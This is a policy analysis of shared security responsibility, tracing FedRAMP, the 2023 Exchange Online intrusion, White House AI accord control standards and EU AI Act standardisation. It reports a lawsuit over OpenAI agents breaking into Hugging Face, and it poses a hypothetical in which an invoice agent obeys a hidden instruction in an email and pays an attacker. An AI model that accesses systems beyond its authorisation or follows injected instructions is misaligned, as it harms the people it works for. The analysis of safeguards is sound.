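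Security managers organised separately. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *History*, Jim Reavis called for action at a meeting of security chiefs in Las Vegas in November 2008, then founded the alliance with Nils Puhlmann. Dozens of volunteers wrote its first guidance in time for a security conference in 2009. The guidance covered 15 subjects and gave advice to both customers and providers, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Security Alliance Issues Best Practices for Secure Cloud Computing*. Three charter companies, PGP, Qualys and Zscaler, gave the alliance financial and other support, and all three sold security products. But the first board, announced later, also included people from likely cloud customers: eBay, the student lender Sallie Mae and the bank ING.

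In 2010 the alliance published its Cloud Controls Matrix, a list of security controls for cloud services, each matched to the corresponding requirements in other standards. Two years later it opened a public registry where providers describe their security practices. The registry passed 100 entries in 2015.

That same year ISO, IEC and the ITU jointly published ISO/IEC 27017. It adapts ISO's general catalogue of security controls to the cloud, and often gives the customer and the provider separate advice on the same control. As with other ISO standards, nominated experts wrote it, mostly at their employers' expense. It came out four years after NIST's definition and five years after the alliance's matrix, which fits Biddle's observation that formal bodies tend to get involved once a market has settled.

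The US government's own scheme was more binding. The White House budget office created the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) in December 2011 and required agencies to use it for cloud services. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, runs the programme. The chief information officers of GSA and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security chose its baseline controls, many of them from NIST's 800-53 catalogue. Taxpayers fund the programme office, while each provider pays for its preparation and the outside firm that assesses it.

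### Which duties fall to whom

Mell and Grance wrote about control but did not list security duties. The shared-responsibility model adds the rule that whoever controls a part of the system has to protect it.

If a company rents a machine from a cloud provider to run its invoice program, the provider looks after the building, the hardware and the software that divides one physical computer among many customers. The company installs the operating system and the invoice program, so it must update both. If it rents a platform, the provider takes over the operating system and programming tools, and the company is responsible only for its own program and some of the settings. If it subscribes to finished invoice software, the provider runs everything except a few settings. In all three cases, the company decides which employees have accounts and what they can see.

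| Duty | Rented machine | Platform | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Fix flaws in the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Choose safe settings | Mostly customer | Both | Both, within the choices the provider offers |
| Manage accounts and permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer |
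| Watch for misuse | Both | Both | Both, using logs the provider controls |

A company that moves from renting a machine to using finished software hands the provider much of its operational work, such as installing updates at short notice. The provider does this work once for all its customers, who see it as part of the infrastructure. The customer's remaining work is still mostly operational: removing the accounts of people who leave, checking settings and responding to alerts.

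The division also affects who gets the blame. If an employee accidentally makes a folder of scanned invoices public, the storage service has worked as described, so the company is at fault and has to explain the leak to its suppliers. That is fair if the provider kept folders private by default and warned users clearly, but less fair if the settings were confusing, because the rule blames whoever made the choice, even when the design made a mistake likely. The widespread registration flaws in MCP servers were mistakes of this kind.

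### What FedRAMP cost and whom it kept out

FedRAMP's founders wanted to avoid having every agency check the same cloud services, so one agency would authorise a provider and others could reuse the result. First the provider wrote a detailed security plan and hired an approved assessor to test its service. A sponsoring agency then reviewed the evidence and decided whether to accept the risk, and then the FedRAMP office did its own check. Some providers could instead go through a joint board of three departments.

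The best data on cost comes from *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Auditors questioned six agencies and 13 providers. Eight providers estimated their costs at between $300,000 and $3.7 million each, or about $12.4 million in total. One provider's estimate of $367,000 covered only its assessor. A small business that also counted staff, contractors and changes to its systems reported $3 million, which is probably closer to the real cost. The sample was too small to represent all providers, and most had not tracked what they spent.

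Agencies reported spending between $12,000 and $706,000 to sponsor a service. The sponsor did the work while other agencies got much of the benefit, a problem similar to the one that slowed DNSSEC. Four providers, two of them small businesses, told GAO they had trouble finding a sponsor. Some agencies wanted to use a service but would not authorise it themselves. A text from a federal advisory committee, published by GSA, called the limited paths to authorisation "a major barrier to entry".

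Some small companies did get in. FedRAMP (2018) said that more than 30% of its providers were small businesses, but that figure covers only companies already in the programme, so it doesn't show how many gave up or never applied. The House Oversight Committee (2024) complained that when the government closed the joint-board route, providers already partway through it were left with "indefinite uncertainty" and continuing monitoring costs.

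By April 2023 FedRAMP had authorised 300 services. Agencies' use of them had grown from 926 authorisations in July 2019 to 1,478, because several agencies could use the same service. Nine agencies admitted that they also used cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation. GAO said the budget office had failed to check compliance, and without such checks even a mandatory scheme does not cover every service.

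It is harder to tell how much security the government got for this money. ProPublica found that FedRAMP authorised GCC High, a Microsoft product for sensitive government data, despite years of doubts about its security. ProPublica also pointed out that companies choose and pay their own assessors. Its reporters wrote that the approval came with "a kind of 'buyer beware' notice" and helped Microsoft expand a business worth billions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*). One case cannot show how well FedRAMP checked hundreds of others, but it suggests that an expensive process could keep out a small company with good security and still let in a large one that had not answered reviewers' questions.

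### What the 20x reform changed

In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a new route called 20x. It removes the need for a sponsor and automates much of the assessment, according to FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026). Providers submit measurements of their security instead of long written descriptions.

Approvals sped up soon afterwards. GSA estimated that authorisation took about five weeks, compared with an average of more than a year in 2024 (Nextgov, *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*, 2025). FedRAMP had approved 49 services in all of fiscal 2024. By July 2025, GSA (2025) counted 114 for the current fiscal year, but only four services had come through the 20x pilot, so most of the increase must have come from faster work on the old route. The five-week estimate probably leaves out much of the provider's own preparation. The total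 number of authorised services reached 502 in the first half of 2026, according to MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services*.

The new route opened to everyone in the summer of 2026, with four classes of certification. FedRAMP (2026) lets a company enter the lowest, Class A, with a SOC 2 Type II report, a commercial audit that many software companies already buy for their private customers. Once a federal customer uses the service, the provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. A company can therefore find out whether agencies want its product before it pays for a full assessment. Classes B and C roughly replace the old low and moderate levels.

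Veterans Affairs has also made it easier to compete for cloud contracts. The department clarified in July that a vendor can win one without already having FedRAMP certification (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*).

In exchange, providers have more to do after approval. Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* explains that they now largely choose and justify their own security methods. But they must file quarterly reports, and the deadline for reporting some incidents is as short as 15 minutes, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). A five-person company may find it easier to get approved than to keep someone available at all hours to report incidents that quickly.

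AI companies have been among the first to benefit. In late 2026 Perplexity became the first company to earn Class C under the full new rules (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification at the same level, and nearly 100 products were in the queue, including at least one from Anthropic. It is too early to judge whether 20x has made services cheaper to certify or more secure. FedRAMP said it lacked data on how widely agencies were using the pilot products.

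The old route will accept new applications until 11 June 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). It will have been open for about fifteen years by then, although providers and agencies have complained about sponsors and paperwork for much of that time.

### The customers who lacked the logs

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counted 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals as victims, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The board, a group of government officials and private experts, interviewed 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

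The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Email services use these keys to mark login tokens as genuine, so anyone with the key can forge tokens. Microsoft's key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the key open business and government mailboxes too. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

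Microsoft provides Exchange Online as finished software, so it was entirely responsible for the keys. Customers could not have replaced the key or known about the flaw. They could only watch for odd activity in their own mailboxes, which required a log called MailItemsAccessed that Microsoft included only in a more expensive licence.

The State Department had bought that licence. Its security team had written its own alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which compared each program's access to mailboxes with the normal pattern. The alert went off on 16 June, and the same day the department contacted Microsoft, which had not detected the intrusion itself.

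The Commerce Department did not have the licence and learned of the intrusion a week later, when Microsoft told it. Microsoft first reported that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed that they had got in by 6 June. Microsoft switched on the better logging for Commerce at that point, but could not supply the department's earlier MailItemsAccessed records because it had never collected them. In Britain, where the victims also lacked the log, the National Cyber Security Centre could not check Microsoft's account of what had happened earlier. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting phones and other devices because of a theory that proved wrong.

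State and Commerce used the same service and faced the same attacker, so comparing them is unusually informative, but it does not isolate the effect of the log. State also had analysts with three years' experience of this kind of attack, and the board cautioned that buying the log would not have been enough without people to study it. Few organisations examined the log in detail. Still, government investigators who re-created the attack concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in it, so the evidence would have existed for every victim if Microsoft had collected the log for all of them.

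The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate, partly because other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on tokens that it recorded in a database when issuing them, so a forged token would not match any record. The board also wanted providers to stop charging extra for basic security logs and to keep them for at least six months. It asked FedRAMP to require free access to these logs, after finding that existing government rules did not consistently require good management of signing keys.

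Microsoft revoked the key and fixed the flaw by early July 2023, and by the time of the report it had stopped reserving the log for its more expensive licence. It was slower to correct its public account. In September 2023 it published a likely explanation for the theft, then found that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation. It told the board that the errors were "not material" and did not correct them until March 2024, after repeated questions. In November 2023 Microsoft also announced a broader programme, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a member of the board, credited the company with "significant effort" to improve its foundations.

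### Where agents fit the model

Some agents fit the cloud model well. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines does most of the security work, as with any other software it installs. One that builds an agent on a model it reaches over the internet resembles a platform customer. One that subscribes to a finished agent mainly manages accounts, permissions and approvals. FedRAMP already certifies such products as cloud services. *Vanta's Cloud Offering Achieves FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (Edwards, 2026) describes one marketed as an "agentic trust platform". Certification can give an agency evidence about how the provider protects its systems, but much less evidence about whether an agent will stop and ask before it renews a $1 million contract.

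The model fits less well when several companies each control part of an action. For example, the invoice agent might read an email with a hidden instruction and pay an attacker.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have done | What its records might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model was trained | Made the model better at ignoring instructions in emails | Which version of the model answered |
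| Agent builder | What the model reads and which tools it can use | Kept text from emails out of the choice of account | The steps the agent took |
| Tool provider | What the payment tool accepts | Rejected an account that was not on the approved list | The exact request it received |
| Deployer | Permissions and approvals | Required a person to approve payments to new accounts | Who set the permission and who approved the payment |

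In the cloud model, an outdated operating system on a rented machine is the customer's problem because only the customer could have updated it. With an agent, any one of four parties might have stopped the payment, so responsibility can't be assigned to one party just by asking who had control. The parties can also blame one another. The developer can say, as Anthropic told NIST, that no model resists every attack, and the builder can say that the deployer should have required approval. Responsibility is easier to assign when one company fills two or three of the roles, as Anthropic does when it sells an agent built on its own model.

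A second difference is that the text an agent reads can change what it does. A rented server stores an email the same way whatever it says, so the provider can promise to secure the server without knowing what customers keep on it. A model developer cannot make an equally firm promise, because the next email an agent reads might contain an untested attack. A model update can also make the permissions a deployer has granted too broad, even if they were safe for the old version.

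The Exchange Online case suggests that whoever has to detect a problem should get the necessary records without paying extra. NIST could adopt this rule before it works out the full division of responsibilities. The invoice agent's deployer would need to see what the model read, which versions of the model and tool the agent used, and what the payment tool received. Three other companies may hold those records.

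How long logs are kept matters too. The 30-day minimum that Hayum and colleagues suggested would have covered the 17 days between the first known access to Commerce's data and Microsoft's warning. But the hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so 30 days of logs would have missed the beginning. The board's six months would have covered all of it, but would have required storing far more data, some of it about people's private work.

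## How voluntary agent standards become hard to change

No law requires a company to use MCP or follow NIST's October practices. A voluntary text can still gain force once a buyer, lawmaker, auditor, insurer or court relies on it, or once developers install it along with their software. Agent standards have so far gained force fastest through software. The next texts likely to gain force are the control standards that six AI companies have promised to have in place by 31 January 2027, which the companies will apparently write themselves.

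### Six routes from optional to expected

Governments can make a standard a condition of selling to them. FedRAMP did this with controls from NIST's 800-53 catalogue, and it now certifies agent products under rules written for cloud services. A law can also require companies to follow a standard or, like the EU AI Act, make legal compliance easier for those that do.

Auditors need written criteria, and whatever text they use gains force because companies prepare for the questions they expect. Under the White House accord of September 2026, six AI developers will soon face such audits.

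Insurers can achieve much the same through prices. Suppose an insurer charges a firm $50,000 a year but takes off $10,000 if the firm's agents use short-lived credentials. If the credentials cost $6,000 a year to run, the firm will adopt them even if no law requires it. But The Box Commons told NIST about insurers excluding AI risks altogether, and an exclusion gives companies no standard to meet. Insurers will push companies towards a standard only if they restore the cover in exchange for particular controls.

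Courts matter because a negligence case depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care. Suppose the invoice agent sends $200,000 of a client's money to a fraudster, and NIST guidance had recommended a list of approved accounts. The client's lawyer would ask why the company had no such list. The company could still win by showing that it had other safeguards, but it would have to explain why it did not follow the guidance.

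Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the best-known agent lawsuit, a class action against OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unauthorised computer access and argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying the agents acted on their own. A court could decide that claim without ruling on what a careful developer would have done. Meanwhile, Anthropic's share prospectus warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and a company worried about such claims has good reason to follow any recognised guidance it can later show a judge.

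Software defaults, such as those in MCP's official kits, do not depend on any of these institutions, because they take effect as soon as a developer installs the software.

### The accord's control standards

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The White House now lists xAI's place under SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

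1. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. These should also stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

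The accord gave no dates. The companies agreed on the dates with the government's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An internal team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | 31 December 2026 |
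| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by an independent board committee (an aim, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies themselves appear to be writing the January standards. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying the signatories will have "minimum internal standards" in place. The accord also commits them to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. It is unclear whether they will write one shared minimum or six separate documents. Outsiders would find six documents harder to compare, while a shared one would be more likely to spread to other companies.

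The government has a supervisory role. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord. The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, but did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists "model control and accountability" as one of the report's three subjects.

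That meeting started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which ends around 12 February. The companies' standards are due less than two weeks earlier. They would be an obvious starting point for an official who wanted to propose rules on model control at that point, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. None of the five commitments requires the companies to publish the standards or invite comments on them. NIST, by contrast, let anyone respond to its January questions.

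Each company also has to hire an auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the two may agree on the scope of the audit before they have a text to check against. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published rules that the company did not write, whereas here the company may write the rules, choose the auditor and pay for the audit. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

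Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. But the question is fair given FedRAMP, where companies also choose and pay their assessors.

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers about their practices. But Duball notes that Trump left the commission out when he named agencies that could deal with misuse.

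Supporters of the accord see its voluntary nature as a strength. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and mostly welcomes it. Advocacy groups have been more worried about secrecy. Three weeks before the accord, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish a separate voluntary framework for government reviews of advanced models. If a framework is confidential, companies can design their products around it before outsiders have a chance to object to its wording.

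### How European standards gain legal effect

The EU AI Act gives some voluntary standards a defined legal role. The process has four steps:

1. The Act sets a general requirement, for example that a high-risk AI system must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight.
2. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to work out the details, and their joint committee, JTC 21, writes a standard.
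3. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a "harmonised standard".
4. Authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

A company can choose another method, but it has to show that its method satisfies the law. Most companies will probably find it cheaper and safer to follow the standard. This gives JTC 21's members a good deal of influence over what the law means in practice. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, more than half of them come from companies or consultancies.

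In June 2026 EU governments gave final approval to delaying the duties for high-risk systems, which now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Gamba and colleagues expect the technical standards that bear on agents to arrive in 2027, about three years after MCP's release. They argue that these standards will have to work within what the protocols have already settled.

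The Act does not use the term "agentic systems", but most agents still count as AI systems under it, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). However, most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its purpose falls within one of eight areas, such as education or the justice system. An agent that screens job applicants would normally qualify, but the invoice agent probably would not. In that case, a harmonised standard would put no legal pressure on the invoice agent's owner, although customers might still ask the owner to follow it.

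The Act has separate binding rules for general-purpose models, which most agents are built on. Here, too, a voluntary document explains how developers can comply. This code of practice calls for extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach suits agents, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and that each company has a defined role. They also consider accuracy and consistency poor measures of an agent's performance. In one of their examples, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock, but it also sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to employees who asked. The Wall Street Journal tried an improved version, which lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

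Those models are now old, but the measurement problem remains. An evaluator who scored Claude's answers one at a time might have found most of them sensible, because the losses came from the combined effect of a month of decisions. A standard for agents would therefore have to test long tasks as well as single answers. Gardhouse and colleagues add that companies' discretion and their role in writing the standards could weaken any limits the Act places on agents.

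### What happened to ad blockers and spam filters

MCP is too new to show how a voluntary agent standard changes over time. Gamba and colleagues therefore looked at four older technologies that were also promoted as acting for their users. They chose cases that had developed differently, wrote a history of each from existing research, and compared who controlled the infrastructure each technology ran on, the information it used and the goal it pursued.

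| Technology | Early arrangement | Later arrangement | Room for challenge now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Volunteers kept public lists of what to block, which anyone could copy and change | Google limited blocking extensions in Chrome and built in an industry coalition's advertising standards | Full blocking survives on Firefox |
| Recommender systems | Platforms controlled the data, ranking and goals | Platforms moved towards maximising engagement | EU law requires some disclosure and choice, with limited results so far |
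| Robo-advisors | Firms offered automated investment advice under existing financial rules | Firms kept discretion over questionnaires and default funds | Regulators' public procedures |
| Spam filters | Volunteers ran blocklists with fairly open criteria | Large email providers filtered with private data and models | Very little, and senders often cannot learn why a message failed |

Gamba and colleagues found that disputed questions often ended up as technical settings, a process they call "depoliticization". The question of what people should be able to block, for example, became a limit on the number of rules a Chrome extension could load. Google did not ban ad blockers. Its documentation describes the new limits accurately, but a user who reads it will not learn that other designs were possible or that Google, a large seller of advertising, had an interest in the choice.

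Users can benefit from a change and still lose their say in the rules. Gmail and other large services let through far less spam than email services did in the mid-2000s. But a small business whose messages disappear can no longer argue with volunteers over a published rule. Instead, an industry group with restricted membership and private proceedings coordinates much of the policy.

Gamba and colleagues draw three conditions for lasting public challenge from the four histories. Outsiders need to see enough of the system to judge it, infrastructure that the dominant company does not control, and a formal way to contest decisions. Ad blocking on Firefox still meets all three conditions. In Chrome, the filter lists survived, but the software could no longer run them in full.

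A right to challenge can also fail to achieve its purpose. European investment rules required firms to explain how they assess a client's appetite for risk. Firms complied but could still design the questionnaires and default portfolios as they chose. One study found that some investors who had previously held only shares stayed at a platform's default of 50%. A rule on agents could fail in the same way if it required companies to document approvals but let them choose which actions need approval.

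### Other explanations for the same histories

Each history has a less political explanation, and Gamba and colleagues consider several. Spam filtering may have changed simply because spammers and filters kept adapting to each other and better software prevailed. Gamba and colleagues accept that models trained on huge amounts of email handled industrial spam better than volunteers' lists did, but reply that the change also hid the filtering criteria from the public. They concede that their cases cannot show whether better filtering required hiding the criteria. It may have to some extent, since spammers can read published criteria too.

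Google defended its redesign of Chrome's extension interface on grounds of security and speed. The old interface gave broad powers to every extension that used it, including malicious ones, and one study found that about 90% of the blocking rules in the main public list went unused in typical browsing. These problems were real, but Firefox kept the old interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there. That is good evidence that Google had more than one workable design to choose from, though much weaker evidence about its motive.

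A third explanation is that people picked the products they preferred. Gamba and colleagues answer that users of recommender systems never had meaningfully different systems to choose from, because each platform controlled its own from the start. A fourth is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. Gamba and colleagues agree this can happen but argue that open comment periods and judicial review make it harder.

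Gamba and colleagues claim that none of these accounts explains all four histories. That is true, but the histories may not share one cause. Four cases, all American or European, can show that a pattern is possible but not how often it occurs. The researchers say that a technology in which people easily reversed such losses would count against their argument, as would one in which organised challenge lasted without the conditions they describe.

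MCP only partly fits this pattern. The main ad-blocking list ran for five years before the first major commercial arrangement, and volunteers ran spam blocklists for eight years before the industry group formed. MCP had a foundation after 13 months, so its users had little time to organise first. Gamba and colleagues say the foundation's governing board makes the binding decisions, but the eight maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Under either description, outsiders can comment but cannot vote. Anyone may still run their own MCP client and server, which meets part of the condition about independent infrastructure.

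One proposal is to give user and public-interest groups formal standing and a way to challenge changes to the MCP specification on the grounds that they harm users. There are precedents for putting users first. The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical direction, says protocol decisions should favour end users when interests conflict, and W3C's design principles rank users above the people who write web pages. Any challenge procedure would need an exception for urgent security fixes, because an objection could otherwise leave a known weakness open for months.

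### Four tests of the three framings

A framing becomes entrenched when reversing it would mean changing many other things. Four tests help show how entrenched it is: whether later documents reuse it, whether a binding rule refers to it, whether software includes it by default, and how much it would cost to reverse.

| Test | Leading framing | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse in later documents | Infrastructure | NIST's identity paper names OAuth and MCP, and drafts at the IETF build on each other | Firm |
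| Reference in a binding rule | Operations, narrowly | EU duties on human oversight and FedRAMP's deadlines for reporting incidents | Weak for agents |
| Software default | Infrastructure | MCP's official kits | Firm |
| Cost of reversal | Infrastructure | MCP's slow removal of a registration method, and similar cases from the internet | Moderate |

The evidence on reuse is firm because the documents cite each other by name. For example, Carleton's draft adapts the one by Kasselman and colleagues, which relies on OAuth. The conduct framing is becoming more common, though. NIST's January notice mentioned harm by models that nobody had attacked. The accord then included a request that companies prevent unintended access, and the October practices defined a control incident. These texts express a shared concern in different words, and even the NSA's press release defined a control incident differently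 from the document it announced.

The lead is small in binding rules. The EU AI Act makes human oversight a separate duty, but only for high-risk systems and not until December 2027 at the earliest. FedRAMP already binds companies that sell to the government, and its controls cover access and credentials as well as incident reports, so it supports the infrastructure framing too. Neither was written for agents. The EU's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models cover conduct to a limited extent, with a voluntary code supplying much of the detail.

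Infrastructure's lead is clearest in software defaults, because so many developers build on MCP's official kits. But a default can spread a weakness as easily as a protection, and the kits' unchecked launch commands spread this way. Model training can also set a default for conduct, because every customer of a model gets its tendency to ask or not ask before acting. Each model developer currently decides on its own how to train this behavior.

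Infrastructure is hard to reverse because many people have to update their code. MCP's registry has 64,935 entries. If a change broke existing servers and each entry took two hours to fix, the work would total roughly 130,000 hours, or nearly 70 years of full-time work for one person. Many entries are probably abandoned, so the total could be much lower, but someone would also have to update the applications that connect to the servers. By contrast, a developer can change a model's conduct for all its customers with one update, without asking any of them to write code.

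Nobody seems to have measured how hard it would be to reverse the other two framings. Companies write an operations standard into training courses, contracts and audit plans, which each company can revise by itself at some expense. Conduct is easy to change only while it is confined to a model. Once companies report control incidents under an agreed definition, changing the definition would make old and new figures hard to compare, and any insurance policy or contract that used the old one would need rewriting. The agencies can still easily reconcile their definitions.

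### Early choices that people overturned

Many early choices have not lasted. MCP's maintainers replaced their preferred registration method within about eight months. YouTube first recommended videos partly by how often people clicked on them, then switched around 2011 and 2012 to how long people watched. Google announced a replacement for Chrome's old extension interface, another early choice, after ad blockers had relied on it for years.

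In all three cases, the people who controlled the software made the change. Outsiders had a harder time. Ad-blocker developers could not make Google keep the old interface, although their users could move to Firefox.

Governments have also reversed their own decisions. The US government dropped its requirement to buy OSI products after agencies had left much of what they bought unused, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed conflict-of-interest rules for investment firms' algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after the industry objected. A draft or a distant deadline is much easier to reverse than a rule that companies have already paid to follow.

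Some early omissions can also be repaired without replacing the original standard. Email's designers included no way to check who had sent a message. Engineers later added several methods that let a receiving service check whether a server may send mail for a given domain. Large providers could reward senders who adopted these methods by delivering their mail, much as browser makers pushed websites towards HTTPS. This also gave those providers more power over everyone else's email.

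The accord's standards are still easy to change. Until January, the six companies can rewrite them whenever they agree to. Once auditors have built their tests around the text, and perhaps once a federal contract or a law has cited it, the companies will need other people's consent to change it.
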